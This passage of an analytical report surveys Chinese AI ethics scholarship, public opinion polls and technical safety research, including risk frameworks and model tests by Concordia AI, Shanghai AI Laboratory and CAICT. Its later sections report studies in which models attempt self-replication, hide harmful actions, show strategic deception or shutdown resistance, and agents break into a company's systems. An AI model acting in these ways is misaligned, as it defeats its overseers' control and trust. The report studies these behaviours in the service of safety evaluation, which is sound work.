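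Confucian scholars have no compulsory course to teach, and the foreign-funded Berggruen centre supports some of the best-known Confucian work on AI. But a scholar can win state money without using Marxist or Confucian terms. In *阐释的偏差*, a study of how science fiction films misrepresent AI, the Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin acknowledges two state grants whose titles mention neither Marx nor Confucius, one on AI ethics and one on natural language understanding.

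Authors mix Marxist and Confucian vocabulary, so counting words can mislead. *人工智能时代人的多重异化问题探究* (2025) analyses several kinds of alienation, warns that a self-aware superintelligence could make them worse, and then calls for harmonious human-machine symbiosis. It would turn up in a search for either set of terms.

Dates help separate policy influence from obligatory wording. The Party and cabinet offices issued their directive on science ethics on 20 March 2022. Eleven days later, a branch of China's society for the dialectics of nature held a forum on teaching the subject, and three more meetings were held by September. In November, the journal *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* printed papers from these meetings, including one by Wang Tianmin and Gao Jianzhu (2022) on technological alienation. The editors wrote that the directive had prompted the meetings, so in this case policy influenced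 scholarship. Similarly, Zhu Hongwei's *"Human-AI Collaboration" and the Transformation of Labor Forms* opens with a quotation from the State Council's "AI Plus" policy.

Showing that scholars influenced official texts would require an idea that a scholar published first, drafts that show when it entered the text, and evidence that a provision would have been different without it. The UNESCO drafts provide some of this evidence for "harmony". No comparable evidence links Sun's "new alienation" to any Chinese rule.

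Another test is whether removing a phrase would change the rules. The Ethical Norms of 2021 would still give users the right to stop an AI system without the phrase "people-centred", but removing "core socialist values" from the 2025 standards for chatbots would delete the first item on the list of risks that companies have to test for. That item governs what a chatbot may say, not who owns it. A rule that made the most capable models public property, or gave workers a share of the money AI saves, would be much better evidence of Marxist influence. TC260's frameworks distinguish companies by whether they develop, supply or use AI, not by who owns them.

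## Literature reviews and opinion surveys

Literature reviews show what scholars discuss across many articles, which a single essay on harmony or alienation cannot. In the 2022 study that also describes the UNESCO negotiation, Zhu counted the subjects of 262 articles in leading Chinese journals. Opinion surveys reach people who never write for journals, including students and the general public. Both kinds of evidence suggest that many people in China worry about privacy and want binding rules for AI. Survey results on the most severe risks range from 17 to 68 per cent, and much of that range is probably due to who answered and how researchers worded the question.

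### What the journals discussed

Zhu searched China's largest database of academic journals for the phrase "AI ethics" (人工智能伦理), limiting the search to journals in a selective social science index. The search covered 2011 to 2020, but 289 of the 328 results dated from 2020 and only three from before 2019. After discarding 66 articles, nearly all of them off topic, Zhu read the rest line by line and recorded the issues, real cases, solutions and guidelines in each.

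Privacy came up in 99 articles, more than any other issue, which contradicts the common claim that people in China do not care about it. Equality came second, with 95. Many authors complained of "big data backstabbing" (大数据杀熟), in which an online shop uses customer data to charge some people more for the same product. They also wrote about unequal access to AI and about technology companies becoming monopolies, but mentioned sexism and racism only briefly. Fung and Etienne had seen a similar emphasis in the official principles of 2019, where fairness had more to do with regions and markets than with discrimination against individuals.

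Threats to human agency came third, with 88 articles. Some discussed whether artificial general intelligence could be a moral agent, or what would happen if machines surpassed people. Fifty articles mentioned security, and nearly half of these mentions concerned national security, such as an arms race or foreign propaganda made with deepfakes. *Anquan* was evidently as broad a subject in the journals as in official texts. Another 49 articles described limits on freedom, such as algorithms that show people only opinions like their own, though very few used the word "freedom" (自由).

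Proposed solutions appear in 166 articles. The most common was structural reform (73), which included ethics committees and audits of algorithms. New legislation came up 69 times, ethical principles 52 times and international cooperation 23 times. Zhu concludes that Chinese scholars prefer binding law to voluntary principles. The preference looks modest, because another 64 proposals were for a better definition of values, which would also be non-binding.

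The guidelines that scholars cited are a useful check on claims about Confucian or Marxist influence. Scholars most often cited EU documents or the Three Laws of Robotics by the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whether to follow them or to criticise them. The EU's data protection law appeared 43 times, its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI 40 times, and Asimov's laws 37 times. The Chinese expert committee's Governance Principles appeared 21 times.

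Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences. Zhu infers that computer scientists and engineers were missing from the debate, but a search of social science journals was likely to miss them.

### Foreign scandals and domestic silence

Of the articles reviewed, 120 used real cases to support their arguments. They cited Google 41 times, Facebook 32 times and Microsoft 21 times. The Chinese companies they cited most were ByteDance (8 times), the social app company Momo (7) and Baidu (5).

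There were plenty of Chinese cases. In 2016 a student, Wei Zexi, died after trying a cancer treatment he had found through Baidu's search results. Schools had tried headbands that supposedly measured pupils' concentration from their brainwaves, and a Chinese court had heard the country's first lawsuit over facial recognition. Zhu also found very little about AI the government itself had introduced, such as facial recognition for surveillance and the social credit systems that record people's and companies' conduct.

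Part of the imbalance is due to the fame of a few examples. AlphaGo accounts for 28 mentions, Tay (a Microsoft chatbot that began to post abuse) for 19, and Sophia (a robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen) for 15. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol unsettled people but was not a scandal. Scholars anywhere might pick these stories. Zhu did not count the examples in European or American articles, which may also mention Google and Facebook more than any local company.

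China's surveillance cameras and social credit systems were already well known around the world, so a lack of fame cannot explain the silence about the state. Zhu suggests that scholars may avoid domestic cases to stay out of controversy and promote "positive energy", an official phrase for an uplifting tone. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, wrote in an article that was later censored that neither the public nor the government much welcomes intellectuals who criticise society's problems. Zhu's other possible explanation is that journals may have rejected articles that criticised domestic cases, which would then be missing from a database of published work.

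Published articles cannot show which reason matters more, because an author who expects a rejection may never write the critical passage. Interviews with authors and editors, or a comparison of submitted and printed versions, might show this. Lao's experience is evidence that people who criticize openly can suffer for it, but it does not show how often that risk changed an article about AI.

The scholars were not completely silent, either. "Backstabbing" is a familiar complaint about Chinese shopping and travel sites, and most of the scholars who wanted clearer accountability wanted AI companies to bear more of it. They criticised practices without naming the companies, much as CAICT usually does when it reports on model tests. Some discussed surveillance as a privacy problem. Others may have written about facial recognition under the heading of "governance", which Zhu did not search for.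 The evidence also stops in 2020, before China adopted its Personal Information Protection Law, which gave scholars a domestic text to debate.

### The Helsinki comparison

Nan Jiang's master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (2025), extended this approach to 1,442 articles from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 844 were by authors at Chinese institutions and 598 were English-language articles by authors in the EU. For China, Jiang used the same database as Zhu but added an index of science journals and a second word for ethics, *daode* (道德), which refers more to personal morality. Only 158 of the 2,339 Chinese articles initially found came from science journals. Scientists therefore do seem to write less about ethics in Chinese, though many publish in English.

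Jiang had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, judge whether each article discussed each of 29 topics. To check the answers, Jiang coded 78 articles by hand and calculated F1 scores, which are high only if the model finds most of the articles on a topic and seldom reports the topic where it is absent. The model reached the chosen standard of 0.65 in about 73 per cent of cases, each case being one topic in one group of articles. It did worst on Chinese social science articles from 2020 to 2024, which make up 568 of the 844 articles. Jiang excluded three topics, including environmental harm, as unreliable.

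| | Common in both | More common in Chinese articles | More common in EU articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | Autonomy and agency; privacy | Security; uncontrollable AI | Transparency; fairness; inclusivity |
| Solutions | Moral standards; responsible use | Legislation | Human oversight; ethical product design |
| People and bodies involved | Government; the general public | Scholars; companies | International organisations |

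After 2020, Chinese scholars wrote more about privacy, fairness, transparency and technical solutions, and those in the sciences wrote more about severe harms. European scholars wrote less about unemployment, uncontrollable AI and legislation. The evidence for these trends is much weaker than for the overall comparison, because the sample contains only 23 EU articles and 14 Chinese science journal articles from before 2020. Two or three articles could move a European figure by about ten percentage points.

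Jiang's method of correcting the model's errors makes the trends even harder to interpret. For each topic in each group of articles, Jiang multiplied the model's answers (1 for yes, 0 for no) by the share that hand-coding had shown to be correct, then rounded the result. A share of 0.8 therefore left every yes unchanged, while a share of 0.4 turned every yes into a no. The correction could delete a topic from a whole group on the basis of ten hand-coded articles or fewer. A topic might seem to fade between two periods only because the model's share of correct answers was too low in the second.

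Jiang attributes the Chinese interest in security to Confucian concern for social stability, and the interest in legislation to trust in a virtuous government. The model did not measure Confucian ideas, so the data cannot support either explanation. A simpler explanation for the interest in legislation is that European scholars had less need to ask for a law, because the EU's data protection law had applied since 2018 and its AI Act was forthcoming.

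Jiang and Zhu both found that privacy and human agency are among the main concerns of Chinese scholars and that many of these scholars want legislation. Jiang reports that Chinese authors wrote more about particular rights, such as privacy, but used the term "human rights" less, possibly because Western countries often criticise China's record. Zhu had earlier found the same pattern with the word "freedom". It seems that scholars could discuss much of the substance as long as they avoided the politically loaded word. But the two studies are not independent, since Jiang followed the structure of Zhu's review and probably included some of the same articles.

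Zhu and Jiang differ on international cooperation. Zhu found few proposals for it and called the shortage worrying. In Jiang's larger sample, Chinese scientists called for it more often than Chinese social scientists did, perhaps because restrictions on chips and technology affect their work. Jiang did not record which scandals authors cited, so the evidence that authors don't mention domestic ones comes from Zhu alone.

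### Researchers and students

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports an early Chinese survey on strong AI, defined as AI that matches or surpasses people in every kind of intelligence. Zeng Yi ran the survey online in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Zeng and Sun shared the questionnaire partly through friends' groups on WeChat and received 1,032 valid answers. About 76 per cent of the AI professionals surveyed thought strong AI was achievable. Of all respondents, 77 per cent thought people should develop it and 68 per cent thought it would pose an existential risk to humans.

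If the same people answered both questions, at least 45 per cent wanted people to build strong AI even though they considered it a threat to human existence. The two answers are compatible, because a respondent could answer yes to the question about risk while thinking the danger remote. The most common fear in the written answers was that strong AI would be uncontrollable, and the main reason given for building it was productivity.

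AI scholars and developers made up only 29 per cent of the survey's sample, although it is often treated as a poll of AI experts. Another 38 per cent came from professions outside research. Of the 63 respondents with honours from Chinese scientific bodies, 72 per cent were worried and 79 per cent favoured development, both slightly higher than among the rest. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance. Comparable surveys of Chinese AI researchers since ChatGPT's release are hard to find.

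In Zeng and Sun's survey, 89 per cent of respondents chose some date for strong AI, from the near future to "after 2120". The most popular single choice was 2050. A later survey of students wrongly cites this result as about 90 per cent expecting strong AI "after 2120", which makes Chinese respondents look far more sceptical than they were.

*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024), by two researchers at Peking University, reports answers from 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University. The researchers collected the answers in April 2024 through online forums open only to current students, and paid each student 3 to 20 yuan. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 85 per cent thought the Chinese government should regulate it. Only 35 per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems,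 while 43 per cent opposed one. About 61 per cent did not believe that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

The students ranked surveillance as the top risk of AI, whereas scholars had written little in the journals about the state's use of facial recognition. The students had less to lose than a professor who signs an article, although they gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment. They also did not have to specify whether they feared surveillance by companies, foreign governments or their own government. People may express a worry in response to a general question that they would not express about a particular ministry.

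### Wording and social pressure

The same students expressed different levels of concern about human extinction from AI depending on the question. When they chose the most worrying risk posed by AI, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. When researchers asked them directly whether AI could threaten human existence, 17 per cent agreed that it could.

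*The State of AI Safety in China*, a Concordia AI report (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), describes a March 2024 poll in which the state-backed news outlet The Paper asked a fourth version of the question. Sixty-three per cent of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of all respondents were under 35, and it is unclear what The Paper meant by "loss of control". Respondents might have pictured a rogue superintelligence, or just a technology that regulators could not keep up with.

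| Survey | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun, 2021 | 1,032 people, 29% of them in AI | Whether strong AI poses existential risks | 68% yes |
| The Paper, 2024 | Mostly people under 35 | Whether AI's development might lead to loss of control | 63% agreed |
| Student survey, 2024 | 1,028 students at two elite universities | Whether AI could threaten humanity's existence | 17% agreed |

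The surveys in the table each used different wording and questioned a different group of people, so the results do not show that concern fell between 2021 and 2024. Zeng and Sun asked people to imagine that strong AI already existed. The students also had to judge whether AI would ever become that powerful, and only half of them thought it would surpass human intelligence.

Foreign surveys of AI researchers have the same problem. People are nearly always more likely to report fearing a danger when a question names it than when they have to think of it themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents in one large poll put the chance of AI causing extinction, or similarly severe disempowerment, at 5 per cent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because he thought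 many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" point of view. In another survey, researchers could name whatever worried them most about AI, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems.

Social pressure is harder to measure. The Chinese government promotes AI as a national priority, so some people may feel that criticising it is unpatriotic, and few would want to tell a stranger that the government should stay out of something. A reader of the student survey asked what share of Chinese people say the government should regulate anything at all. One of the researchers replied that they knew of no survey that had asked this and that the question might be "a bit of a taboo". Without that figure, it is impossible to tell how much of the 85 per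 cent support is specific to AI. American polls that the researchers cite also show high support for regulating AI, ranging from 55 to 82 per cent depending on the wording.

A list experiment can reduce the pressure on people answering sensitive questions. Researchers show one random group a list of harmless statements and a second group the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "The government uses too much AI surveillance." People report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit to it. Neither Zeng and Sun nor the Peking University researchers used this method.

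### Public optimism and the fear of losing work

There is much less research on public opinion about AI in China than in the United States. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that 8.4 per cent covered China and 28.3 per cent the United States. Hardly any of the studies dealt with artificial general intelligence. The review also found that attitudes depend heavily on how AI is used, with more support for AI that helps doctors diagnose patients than for AI used in surveillance, so an overall figure for optimism averages very different attitudes.

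In opinion surveys, China is one of the countries most optimistic about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on a survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out in 30 countries in spring 2025. China and Indonesia had the highest levels of excitement about AI products, and fewer than half of Chinese respondents said such products made them nervous. About 78 per cent of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, compared with 56 per cent worldwide. According to Asterisk's essay *China's Last Bus*, which cites the same report, more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans.

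The gap between China and the United States almost disappears when people are asked about their own jobs. In an S&P Global (2026) survey of internet users, 47 per cent in China and 45 per cent in the United States agreed strongly or somewhat that they feared losing their job to AI one day. The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) describes most of the Chinese workers interviewed as somewhat anxious. One designer was worried but saw no choice except to keep learning to use AI.

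These results are compatible because Ipsos asked about products and services, which people mostly encounter as customers, while S&P Global asked about a threat to their income. A translator, for example, can enjoy using a translation app and still fear losing their job.

The essay in Asterisk goes further and argues that some of the enthusiasm is a form of fear. More than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and officials presented the change as inevitable. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes a "last bus" mentality that grew out of those years, in which people rush towards each new opportunity because they expect no second chance. On this view, a worker may tell a pollster that AI is beneficial because refusing it seems too dangerous, and the pollster would record that answer as optimism.

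This is a plausible account of how confidence and anxiety can go together, but no poll has yet tested it. Ipsos found similar optimism in Indonesia and Malaysia, which did not go through China's state-sector layoffs, so the layoffs can be only part of the explanation. Pollsters might do better to ask whether people would still want AI at work if their colleagues and competitors could not use it. Those who answered no would want AI only because they fear falling behind.

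Sampling probably adds to the apparent optimism. A survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found that more than 80 per cent of employees in China regularly used AI at work. Stanford HAI warns that online samples of this kind can include too many young, urban and educated people. The differences between countries remained after the researchers took age and education into account, but they could not correct for the absence of people who never go online.

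Concern about privacy is older than the current wave of AI. *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018) reports a survey of 8,000 people by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent's research arm, in which 76 per cent saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy. The result is more believable because state television and a technology company were unlikely sponsors for a finding that embarrassed the industry.

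### Online debate

Internet posts avoid some of the problems of surveys because people choose the subject and the words themselves. But according to Zhu, two studies of such posts reached opposite results. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found a lively and varied debate, in which many people worried about the long-term future of humanity. Jing Zeng and colleagues found that people mostly discussed AI's economic potential, with little criticism. The two teams searched different platforms, and public interest in AI ethics was growing quickly at the time, either of which could explain the difference. Censors and platform managers may also have removed critical posts before anyone could count them, and people who post about AI are not representative of the public.

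The circulation of foreign warnings about AI is a newer measure of online interest. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published by AI Frontiers, traces Chinese online articles about several Western essays on advanced AI. Two of the essays, "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", each inspired more than 20 articles and probably reached over a million readers. The Paper, the outlet behind the 2024 poll on loss of control, covered both. View counts do not show whether readers found the essays frightening, exciting or absurd. All the essays appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, which suggests that censors did not block discussion of catastrophic AI risk as such.

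## Technical safety research and model testing

Computer scientists were almost absent from the journals that Zhu reviewed, but they now produce much of the Chinese evidence on severe AI risks. They often publish in English, in preprints and conference papers, and run experiments on some questions that philosophers had argued about in principle. Yuan Wei, for example, reasoned that a machine without purposes of its own could not come to rule people. Engineers at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 21 models in simulated situations, such as a cut in their computing resources, and recorded whether the models tried to copy themselves.

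### Counting the papers

Concordia AI's spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before. By mid-2026 the figure was 50 to 60, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that draws on Concordia AI's July 2026 edition and its database. The episode's notes describe growth of more than tenfold from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023. Measured from Concordia AI's earlier figure of 6, the growth is eight- to tenfold.

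For the 2024 report, Concordia AI counted papers and preprints that had substantial contributions from Chinese authors and studied either large models or AI models for scientific research. It left out work on smaller models, even where this was relevant to safety, and work on protecting AI systems from theft or intrusion. These rules probably affect the trend, because as AI research turned to large models, more safety papers would have qualified even if researchers had become no more interested in safety. Showing whether safety's share of Chinese AI research has grown would also require a count of all Chinese AI papers.

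To identify the main research groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three people named on each paper, who probably guided the work. A group qualified if one of its members was among them on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. The October 2023 list had 13, but its standard for inclusion was much lower. Eight of the eleven had a leading safety researcher who had been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference or ranked in the top 2 per cent of the field by citations. Established scientists had therefore taken up the subject, though their earlier honours are weak evidence of the quality of their safety papers.

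In 2024, alignment was the most popular topic and few researchers tried to explain how the largest models work internally, though that has begun to change. The Cognitive Revolution lists two papers from March 2026 on the internals of language models, one of which examines the gap between a model's compliant answers and its internal representations.

### The Peking University survey

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which Ji Jiaming and colleagues released in October 2023, gave Chinese engineers an overview of the field. Peking University led the work, with co-authors from Britain, the United States and Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who had co-written the 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI were among the contributors.

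Ji and colleagues set four goals for an aligned system. It should work reliably in unfamiliar conditions (robustness), have reasoning that people can understand (interpretability), let people direct and correct it (controllability), and respect human values (ethicality). The survey also explains how a system can fall short of these goals, which the Beijing AI Principles had not done. A chatbot trained to please its raters may learn to flatter them, a case of "reward hacking". A system may also learn a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behavior in other situations, and a capable one might behave well only while people are watching.

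The survey divides the remedies into two halves of a cycle. In "forward alignment", developers train a system to behave well, using human feedback and preparing it for situations unlike those in its training. In "backward alignment", they and others check the result through tests, study of the model's internal workings, and governance. Their findings guide the next round of training. The survey's contribution was to organise these methods, most of which came from foreign laboratories.

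Ethicality is the hardest of the four goals to test, because someone first has to decide which values count. Chinese engineers have borrowed little from philosophers in deciding this. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked people in the field whether anyone was trying to base a model's character on Confucian tradition, and found nobody who was. One professor replied that "we're all engineers" and that none of them had really studied philosophy. FLAMES, a set of test questions from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a small exception. It tests models for Chinese values such as harmony, as well as the usual standards of harmlessness.

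### Experiments on loss of control

Besides the cut in resources, the self-replication study tested a surge in demand, which a model might copy itself to handle. The researchers recorded whether each model recognised a need to act, formed an intention to replicate, made a working copy, and checked that the copy had achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A model that intends to copy itself but fails is not yet dangerous, although a more capable successor might succeed. The scenarios gave the models a reason to replicate, so the result does not show how often they would do so in ordinary use.

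Another team, including Xu Wei of Tsinghua, tested 12 leading models on 14,400 simulated decisions in settings such as wars and pandemics. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that many models chose harmful actions without malicious instructions and then tried to hide them. Models that reasoned better often posed higher risks. Zeng Yi's code for symbiosis partly relies on the hope that more intelligent systems will also be more benevolent, and this finding counts against that hope.

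A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu studied how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. People judged a critique of the AI's answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. They often found this easier and did it more accurately, but current models were poor at criticising their own work in the same way. Researchers at South China University of Technology tried to protect open models, which anyone can retrain, by teaching a model to meet dangerous requests with harmless, irrelevant answers. If someone then retrains the model for harmful purposes, its general ability to follow instructions breaks down.

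Test results in this field go out of date quickly. In 2025, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners tested seven leading models on realistic cyberattacks and found that none could get past real defences. They concluded that current models posed no significant threat in practice, as AI Safety in China reported that year, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Yellow lines and red lines

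Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Developers who follow it identify severe risks, set thresholds for them, test their models and decide what to do about the results. A "yellow line" is an early warning sign, and a "red line" is a threshold that developers should treat as intolerable. The lines create three zones:

- **Green.** The developer can release the model in the normal way and keep monitoring it.
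- **Yellow.** The developer should strengthen the protections and control who can use the model and how.
- **Red.** The developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

To classify a model by risk, testers consider where it will be used, who or what might cause harm, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. For example, a model that can plan cyberattacks is less dangerous on a closed research network than as a free download.

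In an analysis published with Concordia AI, the laboratory applied the framework to 18 models across seven areas of risk. No model reached a red zone. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models did for self-replication or strategic deception, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and they called for more detailed study. A later update added tests of AI agents and found that they did not necessarily become less safe by interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

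Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is voluntary, so a developer whose model crossed a red line would decide for itself whether to stop. The laboratory also builds models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe it as perhaps the most technically capable tester in China, partly because building large models teaches engineers how to examine them. But they found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions.

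### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI also runs a public platform that tests models after their release and tracks the results over time. For each area of risk, the platform gives a model a capability score and a safety score, then combines them into a risk index. A more capable model with unchanged safeguards therefore counts as riskier.

The platform's first report, from late 2025, covered models from 15 developers. Over a year, the highest risk index on record rose by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Each record reflects only the riskiest model so far, so it can never fall, and a single developer's model can raise it. Among model families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed at low risk throughout, while the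 Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax became riskier for cyberattacks and then improved.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. On 19 July it launched version 2.0 of the platform, which covered 47 models and added manipulation as a fifth area of risk. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of that rise may come from the new version, if its tests or scales differ from the old ones, so the rise can't simply be added to the 2025 percentages.

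The platform also plots capability against safety, which illustrates Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law. Labenz found that closed models, most of them American, were on or a little above the diagonal, while open models, most of them Chinese, tended to be below it. According to Labenz, OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average, and much of the gap between the countries would disappear without them. Anthropic sponsored the episode, but the American research group FAR.AI separately found that the two companies' models were the hardest to manipulate and that Chinese models were the easiest.

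The gaps between models on the same tests are better evidence than a model's distance from the diagonal, because capability and safety have no common unit. A score of 60 for capability is not equivalent to a score of 60 for safety. If the testers replaced their safety questions with easier ones, every model would move up the chart.

Test results also depend on whether testers examine a model or a service. Chinese chatbots often have a separate filter that deletes an answer as it appears. Concordia AI uses the companies' own online interfaces where it can, so its results may reflect some of these filters. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without them. Labenz heard in China that this matters little because the largest models need expensive hardware. The expense does stop most individuals, but not a well-funded criminal group.

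### CAICT's tests

CAICT began its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The first round included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity. An update in early 2025 covered only hallucinations, and all fifteen models tested gave false information more than 10 per cent of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, took the narrower scope as a sign that the programme was shrinking. He later corrected himself because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of models that write code.

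Those tests, from July 2025, covered 15 open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT, which is close to both government and industry, rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

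In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The products tested now include AI agents, smartphones with built-in AI, and platforms for developing models.

### Why CAICT ranks loss of control low

On 24 November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report in which it accepted that artificial general intelligence might become self-aware and escape human control. It gave this danger a "medium-low" priority, using three criteria: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. AI Safety in China gives these examples of the ranking:

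| Type of risk | CAICT's assessment | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms already seen in current systems | High severity, high likelihood | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low severity, high likelihood, mature technology | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in general AI | Very high severity, low likelihood soon, immature technology | Medium-low |
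| Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage | Limited or not yet real | Low |

This order is defensible because regulators and testers have limited time, data leaks already harm customers, and it is hard to design a test for a system that nobody has built. CAICT also called for long-term monitoring of the danger and technical preparation for it.

On CAICT's scale, a leak of customer data ranks above a possible threat to humanity because it is more likely to happen soon. People who worry more about loss of control can reply that a small chance of an enormous harm may deserve more effort than a frequent but limited harm. Waiting until the technology is mature would also leave too little time if reliable methods of control take ten years to develop.

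Events since the report have also weakened the claim that the technology is immature. Engineers can now study the resistance to shutdown that TC260 described in 2026, although it does not show that people will lose control of AI altogether. CAICT could give such behaviour a high priority and still keep its low estimate for self-aware general AI. Its report already lists "alignment resistance" as a frontier risk.

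AI Safety in China notes with surprise that CAICT's report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly warned about them a few months earlier. These risks come from people misusing AI, so a low estimate for self-aware machines does not justify leaving them out.

### Forbidden content and catastrophic misuse

CAICT found that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods but cover different subjects. Foreign testers focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers focus more on whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values. For example, when CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group examined DeepSeek's R1 model, they found that 6 per cent of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories and called this a new kind of "content security risk".

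Political content and physical danger can therefore appear under the same heading. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 model to evaluate Xi Jinping and to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989, and the model avoided answering. A developer could raise a model's overall safety score by training it to refuse such questions, without making it less useful to someone planning a cyberattack. A foreign government that wanted to rely on a Chinese test result would need a separate score for each kind of risk.

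SALAD-Bench, a safety test from Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes questions on biological and chemical harm, malicious software and attacks on infrastructure. Researchers at Tianjin University test models for power-seeking and for cooperation with other AI systems.

Graylin and Triolo both attended a Shanghai conference in July 2026 but describe official thinking differently. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still defined safety as security and control of information, and he expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress. Triolo thought that Xi's remarks on AI safety at the conference were groundbreaking and that the older meaning of *anquan* was beginning to change. Colville and Sheehan had a similar disagreement about earlier documents.

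### What companies promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed the safety commitments that CAICT's industry alliance had launched. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, increase transparency and outside oversight, and research frontier risks, especially in agents and robots. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked the companies to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025 so that it could collect good examples. This follow-up gave the pledge some substance, but companies faced no penalty for ignoring it.

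At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, three Chinese companies had signed a different set of commitments, which put more emphasis on defining intolerable levels of risk. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Chinese signatories never published the risk frameworks they had promised. Labenz suspects that companies and officials both regard setting standards as the government's job, and would see a company that published its own as overstepping. That may explain why the frameworks weren't published, although the companies knew how their government worked when they signed.

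Concordia AI reported in July 2026 that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation with a model. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Just nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Concordia AI counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted releases, so a company that published one evaluation in five years could raise the first figure while barely affecting the second.

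The lower figure probably makes the record look worse than it is, because many releases since 2021 must have been small or minor versions that posed little danger. The higher figure is too generous, since even the five companies did not publish evaluations for every new model. A count limited to each company's most capable models would be more useful. None of these figures measures the testing that companies do in private.

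Developers told Graylin and colleagues that American chip restrictions leave them with less computing power for safety tests. The shortage may well lead companies to test less, but it cannot explain why they publish so few results, because publishing an existing result takes almost no computing power. The same developers generally treated safety as complying with rules, and no rule they mentioned requires them to publish results.

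There were signs of change in late 2026. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model in September. In October, it reported a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on Kimi's use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, appeared in November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and agreed its fee in advance so that payment did not depend on the outcome. DeepSeek did not review or change the findings. The model's name suggests that this version dates from 13 August, which would put the assessment more than three months later.

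## Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and foreign experts

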